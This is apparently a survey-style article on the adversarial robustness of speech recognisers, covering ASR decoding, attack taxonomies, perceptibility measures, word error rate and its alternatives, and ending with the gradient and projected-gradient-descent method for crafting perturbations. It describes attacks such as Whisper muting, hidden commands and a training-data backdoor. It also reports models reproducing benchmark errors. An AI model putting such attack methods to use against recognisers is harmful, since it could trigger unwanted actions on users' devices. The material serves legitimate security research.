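# Adversarial robustness of automatic speech recognition: attacks, word error rate and safety-critical use

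## How speech recognition works and what makes an input adversarial

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software converts speech into text. People use it to dictate letters and medical notes, caption video, transcribe meetings and phone calls, and give commands to phones, cars and household devices. Nearly every recogniser in use today is based on a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters are set by training on recordings paired with transcripts.

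A person who can work out how a network of this kind responds to its input can often get a completely different output by changing the input so slightly that people notice nothing wrong. Researchers studied this weakness first in image classifiers and then in speech recognisers. Adversarial robustness is a recogniser's ability to keep its transcript accurate when someone deliberately makes such changes to cause errors.

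How much a corrupted transcript matters depends on how the text is used. In a video caption it is a nuisance, but *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that people already used voice-controlled devices to unlock houses and cars, buy things and send messages.

### From sound to numbers

Suppose someone in a hallway takes two seconds to say "lock the front door" to a voice assistant. The sound weakens on its way to the microphone and mixes with its own reflections off the walls and other noise in the house. The microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, a circuit filters and amplifies the voltage, and a converter measures it at regular intervals. At a common rate of 16,000 measurements (samples) a second, the recording is a list of 32,000 numbers, called the waveform. Each is a whole number between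 −32,768 and 32,767.

The recogniser usually picks out the stretches that contain speech, then cuts them into short overlapping frames. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, gives 20 milliseconds as the usual frame length. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, uses 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). At that rate, the sentence in the hallway makes about 200 frames.

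A Fourier transform then works out how much energy each frame has at each frequency. The recogniser groups the frequencies into bands along the mel scale, which imitates the way people judge pitch. A common formula for it is

$$m = 2595 \, \log_{10}\!\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

with $f$ in hertz. The first 1,000 Hz cover about 1,000 mels, while the stretch from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz covers only about 140, so the bands are narrow at the bottom, where people hear fine differences, and wide at the top. Last comes a logarithm, because perceived loudness grows much more slowly than energy does. Whisper keeps 80 bands per frame. Many older systems add one more transform, whose results go by the name of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, but Chen and colleagues note that neural networks cope well without it.

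This step discards information, so many different waveforms produce the same or nearly the same features. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can start from the features of a command and search for another waveform that produces them but no longer sounds like the command to a person.

### From numbers to text

The network computes probabilities from the features, and a decoding step turns those probabilities into text. Recognisers differ most in how they decode. Two designs matter for the attacks in the literature.

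**Connectionist temporal classification (CTC)** is the older of the two. Training transcripts record which words were said but not when, and one speaker may take three times as many frames as another to say "lock". *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves et al., 2006) introduced a way to train without that timing. For every frame, the network assigns a probability to each letter, to the space, and to a blank symbol, which stands for no letter. One choice of symbol per frame makes an alignment. CTC turns an alignment into text by merging each run of repeated symbols into one and then deleting the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, "ll-oo-c-kk" becomes "lock". A double letter is kept only if a blank separates the pair, so "hel-lo" gives "hello" and "hello" gives "helo".

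Many alignments collapse to the same text. The probability of a text $p$ given the audio $x$ is therefore a sum over all of them:

$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to p} \; \prod_{i} y^{i}_{\pi_i}$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the alignments that collapse to $p$, and $y^{i}_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of symbol $\pi_i$ at frame $i$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this sum for the correct transcript. Hannun (2017) calculates in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* that 100 frames and a text of 50 letters allow almost $10^{40}$ alignments, but a dynamic-programming method merges alignments that share a partial result, which makes the sum quick to compute.

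Finding the most probable text is harder, so decoders approximate it. A greedy decoder takes the most likely symbol at each frame and collapses the result, which can miss the most probable text. For example, suppose each of two frames has probability 0.6 for the blank and 0.4 for "a". The greedy decoder picks two blanks and outputs nothing, with probability 0.36, but the three alignments that collapse to "a" have a combined probability of 0.64. A beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once and adds up the probabilities of their alignments, would find "a". Because the decoders differ in this way, adversarial audio tuned against one may produce slightly different text from the other.

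CTC also treats the symbol at each frame as independent of the symbols at other frames, given the audio. In Hannun's example, a speaker says "triple A", which could fairly be transcribed as "triple A" or "AAA". If the first letter is "A", the rest should be "AA" and not "riple A", but CTC cannot enforce this on its own. Developers often add a separate language model to the decoder to score how plausible each candidate text is as language.

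CTC is still in use. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) describes a CTC recogniser that was the fastest on a public leaderboard in September 2026. A companion model came within 0.7% of the most accurate entry.

**The encoder-decoder** design, which Whisper uses, writes its transcript the way a text generator does. The encoder turns a 30-second segment of audio into an internal representation. The decoder then produces tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the audio and on all the tokens before it:

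$$P(y_m \mid x, \, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

Whisper uses special tokens as well as text tokens. The first marks the start of the transcript, and the next indicates which of 99 languages is spoken or that the segment contains no speech. Another sets the task, either transcription or translation into English, and others carry timestamps. The decoder stops when it produces the end token. Nothing in the design forces that token to come late. If it comes first, the transcript is empty, no matter how much speech the recording contains.

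Because each token depends on earlier ones, the decoder is also a language model and can produce likely text that the audio does not support. Radford and colleagues found that early Whisper models inserted plausible but almost always wrong speaker names, because many training transcripts included such names. The team removed this behavior with a short round of further training. Fluent text that corresponds to nothing spoken is called hallucination, and it happens without any attacker.

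Many recognisers combine these components. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) describes a public ranking that covered 86 models by March 2026. It includes models that use CTC decoders, Whisper-style decoders, transducers (which are related to CTC but take earlier output into account) and large language models. In the last group, developers typically connect a trained speech encoder to a language model through a small trainable adapter, and the language model writes the transcript.

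In a cascaded system, by contrast, the recogniser finishes its transcript first and passes the text to a language model, which writes or acts on it. In the hallway, the first stage produces the words "lock the front door", and the second identifies them as a request and operates the lock. In a clinic, the second stage might turn a conversation into a note for the patient's file. Because the second stage receives only text, it has no audio to check the transcript against. If the first stage wrongly writes "unlock", the error looks the same as a correctly transcribed word.

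### What counts as adversarial

An adversarial example is an input designed to make the recogniser err without people hearing anything that explains the error. In the simplest case, the attacker adds a quiet sound $\delta$, called the perturbation, to a recording $x$ so that the recogniser transcribes $x + \delta$ wrongly.

Such sounds are easier to find than one might expect, because the attacker can reuse the training method. Training adjusts the network's parameters step by step until the output approaches the right transcript, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the recording until the output approaches a wrong one. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) attributes the existence of such sounds to the network's large number of parameters, which leaves blind spots where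 the network generalises badly and a person would not think to look.

An input is adversarial if someone made it to cause a recognition error and a person listening to it cannot explain that error. Most inputs that people confuse with adversarial examples fail one of these conditions.

Background noise, such as the sound of a vacuum cleaner, causes transcription errors by covering the speech, whereas an adversarial input is designed to cause them. To check that an attack does more than cover the speech, researchers also play the recogniser ordinary noise of the same length or energy. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses white noise as this control. If the white noise does as much damage as the attack, the attacker has not found a weakness particular to the recogniser.

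Jamming is deliberate, but it works by drowning out the speech for people as well as machines. An unfamiliar accent is neither deliberate nor concealed, and the errors come from gaps in the training data. Those gaps can be large. Radford and colleagues report that models that match a person on a standard set of audiobook recordings make roughly twice as many errors as a person on other recordings. This is a serious fault, and probably a more common cause of bad transcripts than any attack, but it calls for different remedies.

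The transcript of a cloned voice is usually right. The clone deceives people, or software that identifies speakers, about who is talking. The transcript is also right when a stranger shouts "unlock the front door" through the letterbox, and it was right in the incidents Schönherr and colleagues recount, in which ordinary speech in television advertisements set off purchase requests on Amazon's devices. In both cases, the mistake was to obey whoever was speaking.

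### How attacks differ

A targeted attack tries to produce a transcript the attacker has chosen, while an untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong transcript. Some targets are harder to reach than others. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that turning "lock" into "clock" may be easier than turning it into "open". Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, considered untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting because a transcript with "sentense" for "sentence" achieves little. Their argument is reasonable if the attacker wants to issue a command, but it is much less convincing for a medical note, where one wrong drug name would do harm whether or not the attacker chose it.

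Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute directly how each sample of the recording affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters but may still be able to send recordings to the recogniser and study the output, though a commercial service charges for each query and may notice thousands of them. It helps if the service returns probabilities as well as the finished text. The attacker can also build the attack on a surrogate model that they can inspect, and hope that it transfers to the target. The two surveys reach different conclusions about how often that works for speech. Abdullah and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, in which a caller wants to defeat a telephone surveillance system and knows only that some recogniser will transcribe the call.

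Xie and colleagues classify attacks by how much of the utterance the attacker has heard. With perfect information, the attacker has the whole recording and can shape the perturbation to every syllable, but the speech is already over. At the other extreme, the attacker has heard nothing and prepares one fixed sound, called a universal perturbation, to add to whatever anyone says. Live speech falls between the two. The attacker has heard the first few seconds, needs a moment to compute, and has to disturb words that nobody has spoken yet. Once the perturbation starts to play, it also makes the speech harder for the attacker to hear.

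Attacks can reach a speech recognition system at several points. The easiest route is an audio file, because every sample arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it. An over-the-air attack has to survive a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, and a telephone line adds compression and lost packets. Some attacks use ultrasound or laser light instead of audible sound to exploit the microphone's hardware. Attackers can also tamper with the training data. In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues wrote that all existing attacks on audio systems worked on inputs to a finished model, but training-data attacks have appeared since. For example, *GhostWord* (2026) plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output whenever a particular trigger is present.

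These four choices are largely independent, so reported success rates are hard to compare. A white-box attack on a file that reaches its target every time and a black-box attack through the air that succeeds half the time solve different problems, and the second may well be more worrying.

### How quiet is quiet enough

"People hear nothing that explains the error" needs a test, and the literature has used several. Carlini and Wagner compare peaks. They take the largest sample in the perturbation and the largest in the speech, convert both to decibels, and subtract:

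$$dB_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\big(\max_i |\delta_i|\big) - 20\log_{10}\big(\max_i |x_i|\big)$$

If the speech peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 100, the result is 40 − 80 = −40 dB. A more negative value means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech. Carlini and Wagner concede that this may not be a perfect measure. Because it uses only peaks, a single click of size 100 in a two-second clip gets the same score as a continuous hiss that reaches 100 at every sample, though the hiss has 32,000 times the energy.

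The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) counts the energy of the whole perturbation:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The sign is reversed here, so a higher number means a quieter perturbation. *TransferBreaker* (2026) works at 27 dB, so its perturbations have about one five-hundredth of the energy of the speech ($10^{2.7} \approx 500$). At 20 dB, the fraction is one hundredth. *SirenAttack* (2019) cites 20 dB as the recording industry's minimum for imperceptible noise, and Xie and colleagues use the same figure as their limit.

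An SNR of 20 dB does not guarantee that people won't hear the added noise, because SNR is averaged over the whole recording, including the pauses in speech. Words mask a steady hiss at 27 dB, but *TransferBreaker* acknowledges that people may faintly hear it in the pauses. Chen and colleagues object more generally that SNR measures how much the signal has changed rather than what people perceive, as does *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a paper on attacks against speaker recognition.

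The bounds that speech researchers borrowed from work on images suit audio less well. The usual rule for images is that no pixel may change by more than some small amount $\epsilon$, and the audio version applies the same limit to each sample. This works tolerably for images but has little to do with hearing, because the ear responds to energy in frequency bands over short stretches of time rather than to individual samples. A perturbation within the limit can still be audible as a hiss in a silent passage, while one that exceeds it can go unheard under a loud vowel. The bound also steers attacks towards the wrong kind of sound. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, note that it spreads a little noise evenly through the clip, including the silences.

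Masking comes closer to how hearing works. A loud sound hides quieter ones near it in pitch (frequency masking) and quieter ones just before or after it (temporal masking). A 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, for example, raises the level at which a tone of similar pitch becomes audible. MP3 compression uses tables of such thresholds to discard parts of a recording that listeners are unlikely to hear. Schönherr and colleagues used the same thresholds to decide where to put a perturbation. A mel spectrogram imitates the ear's spacing of pitch but does not account for masking, so masked sounds still reach the network.

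In practice the attacker computes a threshold $\theta_x(f)$ for each frequency of the original recording and penalises only the part of the perturbation that rises above it. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which uses frequency masking to protect voices from cloning, writes the penalty as

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f} \max\big(0,\; p_\delta(f) - \theta_x(f)\big)$$

where $p_\delta(f)$ is the perturbation's level at frequency $f$ and $F$ is the number of frequencies. Anything under the threshold costs nothing.

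Qin and colleagues tested whether masking makes a perturbation harder to hear. They recruited 80 people online and asked some of them whether a clip contained any background noise. Listeners reported noise in 19% of untouched clips, 66% of clips with a perturbation limited only by a loudness bound, and 23% of clips with a masked perturbation, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate for untouched clips. Other listeners heard the original and the masked version side by side, and they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A victim who has no original to compare with is in the same position as the first group.

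Listening tests need careful reading. *GhostWord* asked 20 participants to pick the altered word from three candidates or answer "none". They found it 42.4% of the time, which the paper calls only modestly above chance. That seems to understate the difference, since blind guessing among four options gives 25%.

Some researchers no longer try to make the perturbation inaudible. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) claims only that its perturbation is harmless, "rather than true imperceptibility", and compares the noise to that of a café or a street. This weaker goal is reasonable, because people tolerate hiss on recordings and don't conclude from faint café noise behind a voice that the transcript will be wrong. For the same reason, the definition allows a listener to hear the perturbation, as long as nothing they hear *explains* the error.

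### Three hard cases

Abdullah and colleagues sort attack audio into clean, noisy and inaudible. Clean audio, which people hear as normal speech or music but the recogniser transcribes as something else, clearly fits the definition. The other two classes and one more recent attack fit it less well.

An attacker can distort a spoken command until people hear only a meaningless rasp, but a machine can still transcribe it because the features that the recogniser extracts survive. There is no benign original recording to subtract, so $x + \delta$ does not describe this attack and SNR has no meaning. Carlini and Wagner therefore distinguish such hidden commands from their own work, which modifies existing audio. A hidden command is still an adversarial example by the definition above, because listeners who hear the rasp cannot tell why the device has just unlocked the door. The noise is suspicious,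 though, and a careful person might look for its source.

Ultrasonic attacks are harder to classify. The attacker shifts a command above 20,000 Hz, beyond human hearing, and imperfections in the microphone shift it back into the range of speech. The device then carries out a command that nobody heard. This meets the definition of an adversarial input if the transcript is compared with what was audible in the room, but the network correctly transcribed the signal it received, which closely resembled a spoken command. The fault lies in the microphone, so training a better network would not remove it. It makes more sense to treat this as an attack on the hardware, with its own remedies, than to extend theories about neural networks to cover it.

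An adversarial input can also be a short sound played before normal speech. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound that acts on Whisper like the token for the end of the transcript. Playing it before almost any speech leaves the transcript empty, while a random burst of the same length has no effect. They call the sound imperceptible, by which they mean that it is short and quieter than speech, but they also expect it to resemble static. A listener would probably notice it but have no reason to think it affects the transcript. The sound ends before the first word, so it covers none of the speech and a person understands everything that follows. Raina and colleagues compare it to jamming when they discuss using it to protect private conversations, but it works by a different mechanism.

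## Word error rate: how it is computed and what it leaves out

Papers on attacks mostly report the damage as a word error rate (WER), the same figure that developers use to compare recognisers on ordinary speech. Computing it takes two texts. The reference is a correct transcript of what someone said, and the hypothesis is the text the recogniser produced. WER is the number of word errors in the hypothesis divided by the length of the reference:

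$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words the recogniser replaced with other words (substitutions), $D$ the number it left out (deletions), $I$ the number it added (insertions), and $N$ the number of words in the reference.

### Counting the errors

Scoring software can't simply compare the two texts position by position, because a transcript that lost only its first word would then be wrong almost everywhere. It looks instead for the alignment that needs the fewest changes, which is the minimum edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. Let $d_{i,j}$ be the fewest changes that turn the first $i$ words of the reference into the first $j$ words of the hypothesis. Then

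$$d_{i,j} = \min\big(d_{i-1,j} + 1,\;\; d_{i,j-1} + 1,\;\; d_{i-1,j-1} + c_{i,j}\big)$$

At each step, the software can delete a reference word, insert a hypothesis word, or pair the two, which adds $c_{i,j}$ edits, where $c_{i,j}$ is 0 if the words match and 1 if they don't. It records the edit counts in a grid. The first row and column cover the cases where one side is empty, which take $i$ deletions for $i$ reference words or $j$ insertions for $j$ hypothesis words. The software then fills in the rest row by row, and the last cell holds the total number of edits.

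Suppose a doctor says "the patient does not take aspirin and feels well today", which is ten words.

| Transcript | S | D | I | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient does take aspirin and feels well today | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| a patient doesn't take aspirin and feel well today | 3 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| the same, with "doesn't" expanded to "does not" before scoring | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| (nothing) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
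| the correct sentence plus twelve invented words | 0 | 0 | 12 | 120% |

The first transcript reverses the fact about aspirin but has the lowest WER in the table. The second is clumsy but conveys the correct information, and its WER is four times as high. WER has no upper limit, because a recogniser can insert any number of words. In the last row, a complete transcript with some invented words therefore has a higher WER than an empty one. It is not obvious which is worse in practice, because anyone can see that a transcript is empty, but invented words may go unnoticed.

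Several alignments can give the same number of errors. In the second row, "doesn't" could replace either "does" or "not" without changing the count. Fisher and Fiscus, in *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, give the example of "the best of times" transcribed as "the test times", where "test" could stand for "best" or for "of". The standard software of the time ignored how words sound, so it sometimes paired words that have almost no sounds in common. Fisher and Fiscus wrote a version that compares sounds, and 13 speech experts preferred its alignments in 292 of 325 comparisons. The choice of alignment hardly affects the total, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the recogniser wrote in place of "aspirin".

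Choosing the alignment with the fewest changes undercounts errors because some words match by chance. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) reports a simulation by Melvyn Hunt with eight-word sentences and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The simulated recogniser deleted 26.9% of the words and inserted as many words as the reference contained. Alignment gave 0.16% deletions and 73.2% insertions, with a total error rate of about 154% instead of the true 181%. The bias almost disappeared at the error rates of the best systems of the day, but attacks can raise a recogniser's error rate to levels where the bias is no longer negligible.

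### Averaging over many utterances

The word error rate of a whole test set can be either the average of the utterances' rates or the total number of errors divided by the total number of words spoken. Suppose one person says "stop" and the recogniser writes "shop", while another says "lock the front door before you go to bed" and the recogniser gets every word right. The two rates are 100% and 0%, which average 50%, but pooling the words gives one error in ten, or 10%.

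The documentation of Evaluatio, a software library for scoring transcripts, gives the pooled (corpus-level) rate as the standard definition of WER and warns that the average of per-utterance rates is a different quantity. The average gives a one-word command as much weight as a paragraph. That may be right for a voice assistant, but it lets a single short utterance distort the result. For example, if a recogniser transcribes a nine-word utterance perfectly but adds twelve invented words to a correctly transcribed "stop", the average is 600% and the pooled rate is 120%. An "average WER" reported in a paper could be either figure.

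### Spelling, numbers and characters

Twenty percentage points in the table above came from one contraction. To avoid this, researchers normalise both texts, or convert them to a standard form, before scoring. Many use the code that OpenAI released with Whisper. For English, it removes capitals and punctuation, expands contractions, changes British spellings to American ones and writes numbers as digits. For other languages, it does little beyond removing capitals and punctuation.

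The English version has its own bugs. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, collected correct transcripts that it turns into errors. "It's twelve twenty-five" and "It's 12:25" give a word error rate of 66% after normalisation. A correct transcript of "thousand, million, two, thousand, two" written in digits gets 500%, because the code merges the words of the reference into the single number 3002 but leaves the digits in the transcript unchanged. The code also deletes "mm" as a hesitation noise, which removes the unit from measurements in millimetres.

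These are edge cases, but the way numbers are written can also change the WER of a whole test set. On recordings from the Polish parliament, Whisper's WER fell from 15.3% to 13.3% when Kacprzak and Fraś normalised the numbers in both the reference and the transcript with their own tool. They also prompted Whisper to spell numbers out, which made it slightly worse overall. On English speeches, the prompted version's WER was half a percentage point higher than ordinary Whisper's after number normalisation. Without normalisation, it was slightly lower, at 8.38% against 8.46%, because the reference also spelled numbers out. A half-point difference in WER between two recognisers may therefore come only from how they write numbers.

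The count also depends on the language. Spelled out, the year 1984 is one word in German and six in French. Chinese writing puts no spaces between words, so researchers use the character error rate (CER), the same formula with characters in place of words.

The doctor's sentence has 54 characters, counting spaces. Dropping "not" and a space makes four character errors, for a character error rate (CER) of 7.4%. The clumsy transcript has six errors, or 11%. Expanding its contraction reduces that to four, the same score as the transcript that reverses the meaning. CER penalizes near misses such as "feel" for "feels" less than word error rate does, but a missing negation still counts as only a few character errors.

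There is decent evidence that CER matches readers' judgments better than WER does, even in English. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) showed 119 people a reference and two machine transcripts and asked which transcript was better, for 1,000 comparisons. When everyone who judged a comparison agreed, they preferred the transcript with the lower WER 75% of the time and the one with the lower CER 86% of the time. Some of the difference may come from ties, since two transcripts of one sentence often contain the same number of word errors. Sharma and colleagues recommend reporting CER by default. However, the judges were unanimous on only 48% of the comparisons, and all the speech came from audiobooks, where few mistakes have consequences.

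### How it became the standard

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a benchmark test of continuous speech recognition in March 1987, but the laboratories had no agreed way to score it. One laboratory, for example, wrote San Diego as two words, while the shared word list treated it as one. The National Bureau of Standards combined the best features of the laboratories' own scoring programs into a common program, which it distributed for the next round in October. Total error was calculated as word error rate is now, by adding substitutions, deletions and insertions and expressing the sum as a percentage of the number of words in the reference transcript.

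The organisers knew that some errors matter more than others. Pallett notes that a missing "the" accounted for a large share of the errors in good systems and mostly left the meaning intact. The scoring program could flag such cases and accept synonyms such as "max" for "maximum", but neither option was used for the official June 1988 scores. Transcribing "isn't" as "is not" counted as two errors. The organisers also considered checking when each word began and ended, but decided that the extra precision didn't justify marking the recordings by hand.

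*Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) attributes WER's success to its simplicity and reproducibility, which seems right. Once a reference exists, scoring another recogniser takes almost no extra work, and the same two texts always give the same number. Results from different groups are comparable if they use the same normalisation. *Open ASR Leaderboard* uses one scoring procedure across 12 datasets for this reason.

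### Is there one correct transcript?

Using WER to measure quality assumes that the reference is the only correct transcript, that every word matters equally, and that how the text is used makes no difference. The first assumption does not always hold. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) checked VoxPopuli, a widely used set of European Parliament speeches. They had four recognisers transcribe each test clip and flagged the places where all four differed from the reference in the same way. About 40% of the clips and 3% of the reference words were flagged, and human annotators had also marked 93% of the flagged errors. In a typical case, the speaker says "Thank you Mr President" and the reference has only "Mr President".

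A recogniser that wrote down exactly what people said would therefore score about 3% on this test, not zero. Some recognisers score lower by reproducing the errors in the reference transcripts. Lebryk and colleagues found that the highest-scoring open models often output the erroneous reference even though the audio contradicts it, and sometimes output a number from the reference after the researchers had silenced it in the recording. The same models were mostly faithful to the audio on speech from outside the benchmark. A low WER on a public test is thus partly evidence that the model is familiar with the test.

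### Do all words count the same?

The doctor's sentence is an invented example, and such cases could cancel out over a large test set. *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (Wang, Acero and Chelba, 2003) provides the classic evidence that they don't always. The system it studied answered spoken questions about air travel. It had to identify the type of request (the task) and fill in details such as cities (the slots). Wang, Acero and Chelba replaced the recogniser's usual language model, which predicts each word from the two before it, with one built from the grammar that the system used to interpret requests.

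The new model had a higher WER than the old one (12.0% versus 8.2%) but made fewer task errors (5.6% versus 7.9%) and slot errors (9.8% versus 11.6%). Its mistakes tended to be in words that didn't matter to the task. For "find me a flight that flies from Memphis to Tacoma", it produced "the flights" instead of "that flies", an error that gives a WER of 20% but doesn't affect the search. The old model was more likely to get important details wrong, such as transcribing "Alaska airlines" as "last the airlines".

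This result shows that WER and understanding accuracy can diverge, but not how often they do. The new model came from the same grammar that then interpreted its output, an arrangement about as favourable to it as possible. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a more accurate recogniser, the two models had nearly equal slot error rates, at 9.0% and 8.8%, though the new model still reduced task errors from 6.8% to 3.8%. They concluded that slot errors follow WER more closely when WER is low.

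Favre, Cheung and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Human Utility Evaluation of ASR Systems*, tested whether WER predicts how useful transcripts are to people. Their 98 participants played a newly hired executive who had to find out what design teams had decided about a remote control. For each meeting, they had 25 minutes and a summary made of transcribed lines. The transcription was either correct or came from one of four recognisers with WERs between 27% and 49%. Participants earned points for decisions and arguments they found and lost points for decisions they made up. The correlation between WER and score was 0.017, close to zero.

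Participants could click on a line and play the video from that point, so many of them may have used the transcript as an index to the recording. The result therefore doesn't show that transcripts with half the words wrong are fine. Someone who has only the text can't check it against the recording, and neither can a language model in a cascaded system. Favre and colleagues say that there is probably no better measure than WER if the transcript is the end product.

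Some evidence does support WER as a predictor of task success. In *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on Performance*, Sanders and Le analysed sessions from 2000 and 2001 in which paid users planned trips by talking to systems from eight research groups. According to Favre and colleagues, the study found that WER correlated highly with whether users completed the task, even at high error rates, but had little effect on their satisfaction while it stayed below 35%.

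These results conflict less than they appear to. Across a wide range of systems doing the same job, those with a higher WER are generally less useful. But WER is a poor guide to which of two systems is more useful when their scores are only a few percentage points apart or when they make different kinds of mistakes.

### Scoring the meaning instead

Researchers have proposed many replacements for word error rate. The simplest still count words but give some, such as names, more weight. Others compare meanings. *Semantic Distance* (2021) introduced SemDist, which converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the distance between the two lists. In the comparison by Sharma and colleagues, the best version of SemDist agreed with readers slightly more often than character error rate (CER) did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Measures of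 this kind can also miss important errors, such as "depart at fifty" in place of "depart at fifteen", because the two sentences are nearly the same.

Newer measures use a large language model as a judge. Answer Error Rate is computed by generating questions from the reference, having a model answer them once from each transcript, and counting the answers that differ. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses a single yes-or-no judgment of whether enough meaning survives to carry out the speaker's intent.

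Defenders of WER usually reply that such judgements require a lot of computation and are unstable. Answer Error Rate takes four calls to a language model for every pair of texts, so even a modest comparison of seven recognisers on three datasets, with about 35,000 pairs, takes about 140,000 calls. The score can also change with the wording of the prompt, or between runs with the same prompt. This is a serious objection for a benchmark, where people want to know whether a system has improved by half a point since last month.

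SITAR, a measure from October 2026, is an attempt to get around it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, sort errors by what they change:

- At the lowest level, only the expression changes, as with a repeated "I" or an added "uh".
- At the middle level, the reader understands something differently but the outcome stays the same. One of their examples turns "the figures look right" into "most of the figures look right" in a message about a draft that still needs approval.
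- At the top level, the outcome changes. In the same message, an instruction not to send the draft before approval becomes permission to send it.

The worst error sets the base score, 0, 1 or 2, with an adjustment of a third where the labels conflicted. Further errors add less and less. For $n$ errors that are all at level $k$, with no adjustment, the score is

$$S = k + \frac{1 - \rho^{\,n-1}}{3}, \qquad \rho = 10^{-1/6} \approx 0.68$$

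and dividing by 7/3 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term never reaches a third, so no number of "uh"s adds up to one reversed instruction. If losing "not" from the doctor's sentence is a top-level error, it scores 2, or 0.86 after division. The clumsy transcript, with three lowest-level errors, scores 0.08. WER had them the other way round.

The levels in the training data came from language models. Lu and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on 10,199 pairs to predict the score directly from the two texts. This smaller model runs without calling a large model and always gives the same score for the same pair.

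SITAR's validation used 30 English passages and 11 faulty versions of each, making 330 pairs. Two doctoral students labelled the level of each error and agreed on 90% of them (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On average, SITAR put two versions of the same passage in the expected order 84% of the time. This rose to 91% when the versions differed in their number of top-level errors and fell to 65% when they differed only in "uh"s and repetitions, an appropriate pattern for a measure of consequences.

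The 84% figure is probably too high. Lu and colleagues disclose that they chose the 30 passages from 35 after looking at SITAR's scores, keeping those that best separated middle-level from top-level errors. The students also never ranked the transcripts. The expected order came from applying SITAR's counting rule to their labels, so the test shows that the small model learned the rule fairly well but gives much less evidence about whether people would accept it.

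Another of their tests deletes "not" from four different 19-word passages. WER is 5.3% each time. SITAR gives 0.68 when the deletion reverses the reason for choosing a flight and 0.71 when it reverses the choice itself. It gives 0.80 when a colleague wrongly becomes available for lunch and 0.83 when she wrongly becomes available for the meeting. Within each pair, the more serious error sensibly scores higher. But the lunch error also scores higher than the wrong choice of flight, which is hard to defend. This suggests that SITAR scores are safer for comparing transcripts of the same speech than for comparing errors in different conversations.

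The choice of measure can change which recogniser looks better. On LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings, the small version of Whisper has a WER of 4.0% and the large version of wav2vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser from Meta, has 2.9%. Whisper does better on SITAR, at 0.10 against 0.13, and very slightly better on Answer Error Rate. Wav2vec 2.0 does better on SemDist, as it does on WER.

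## Perturbations computed for a single recording

An attack is easiest when the attacker has a finished recording, a copy of the recogniser with all its parameters, and no deadline. Researchers developed the basic method for this case, and most attacks on live speech or commercial services adapt it.

### Following the gradient back to the sound

A recogniser turns the 32,000 samples of "lock the front door" into probabilities through a long series of small calculations, nearly all of which have a derivative. The attacker combines these derivatives, working from the output back to the input, to find how much the probability of a transcript would change if any one sample were slightly higher. These rates of change, one for each sample, make up the gradient. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to calculate the gradient for the network's parameters.

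To reach the waveform, the calculation also has to pass through the Fourier transform and the logarithm that come before the network. Schönherr and colleagues treated these steps as extra layers of the network, which gives

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial F}\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial \chi}\cdot\frac{\partial \chi}{\partial x}$$

where $L$ is the loss (a number that falls as a given transcript becomes more probable), $F$ the network's output, $\chi$ the features and $x$ the waveform. The last factor has an awkward consequence for the attacker. A logarithm is steepest near zero, so a small amount of added energy changes the features most where the recording has little energy. Other things being equal, the gradient pulls the perturbation towards quiet moments and quiet frequencies, where the speech does least to cover it.

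An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true transcript $y$, and a targeted attack lowers it on a chosen transcript $t$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, t)$$

Attackers usually solve either problem with projected gradient descent (PGD). They change every audio sample slightly in the direction that helps the attack, scale or clip the perturbation if it exceeds the limit $\epsilon$, compute a new gradient from the altered audio, and repeat these steps tens or hundreds of times.

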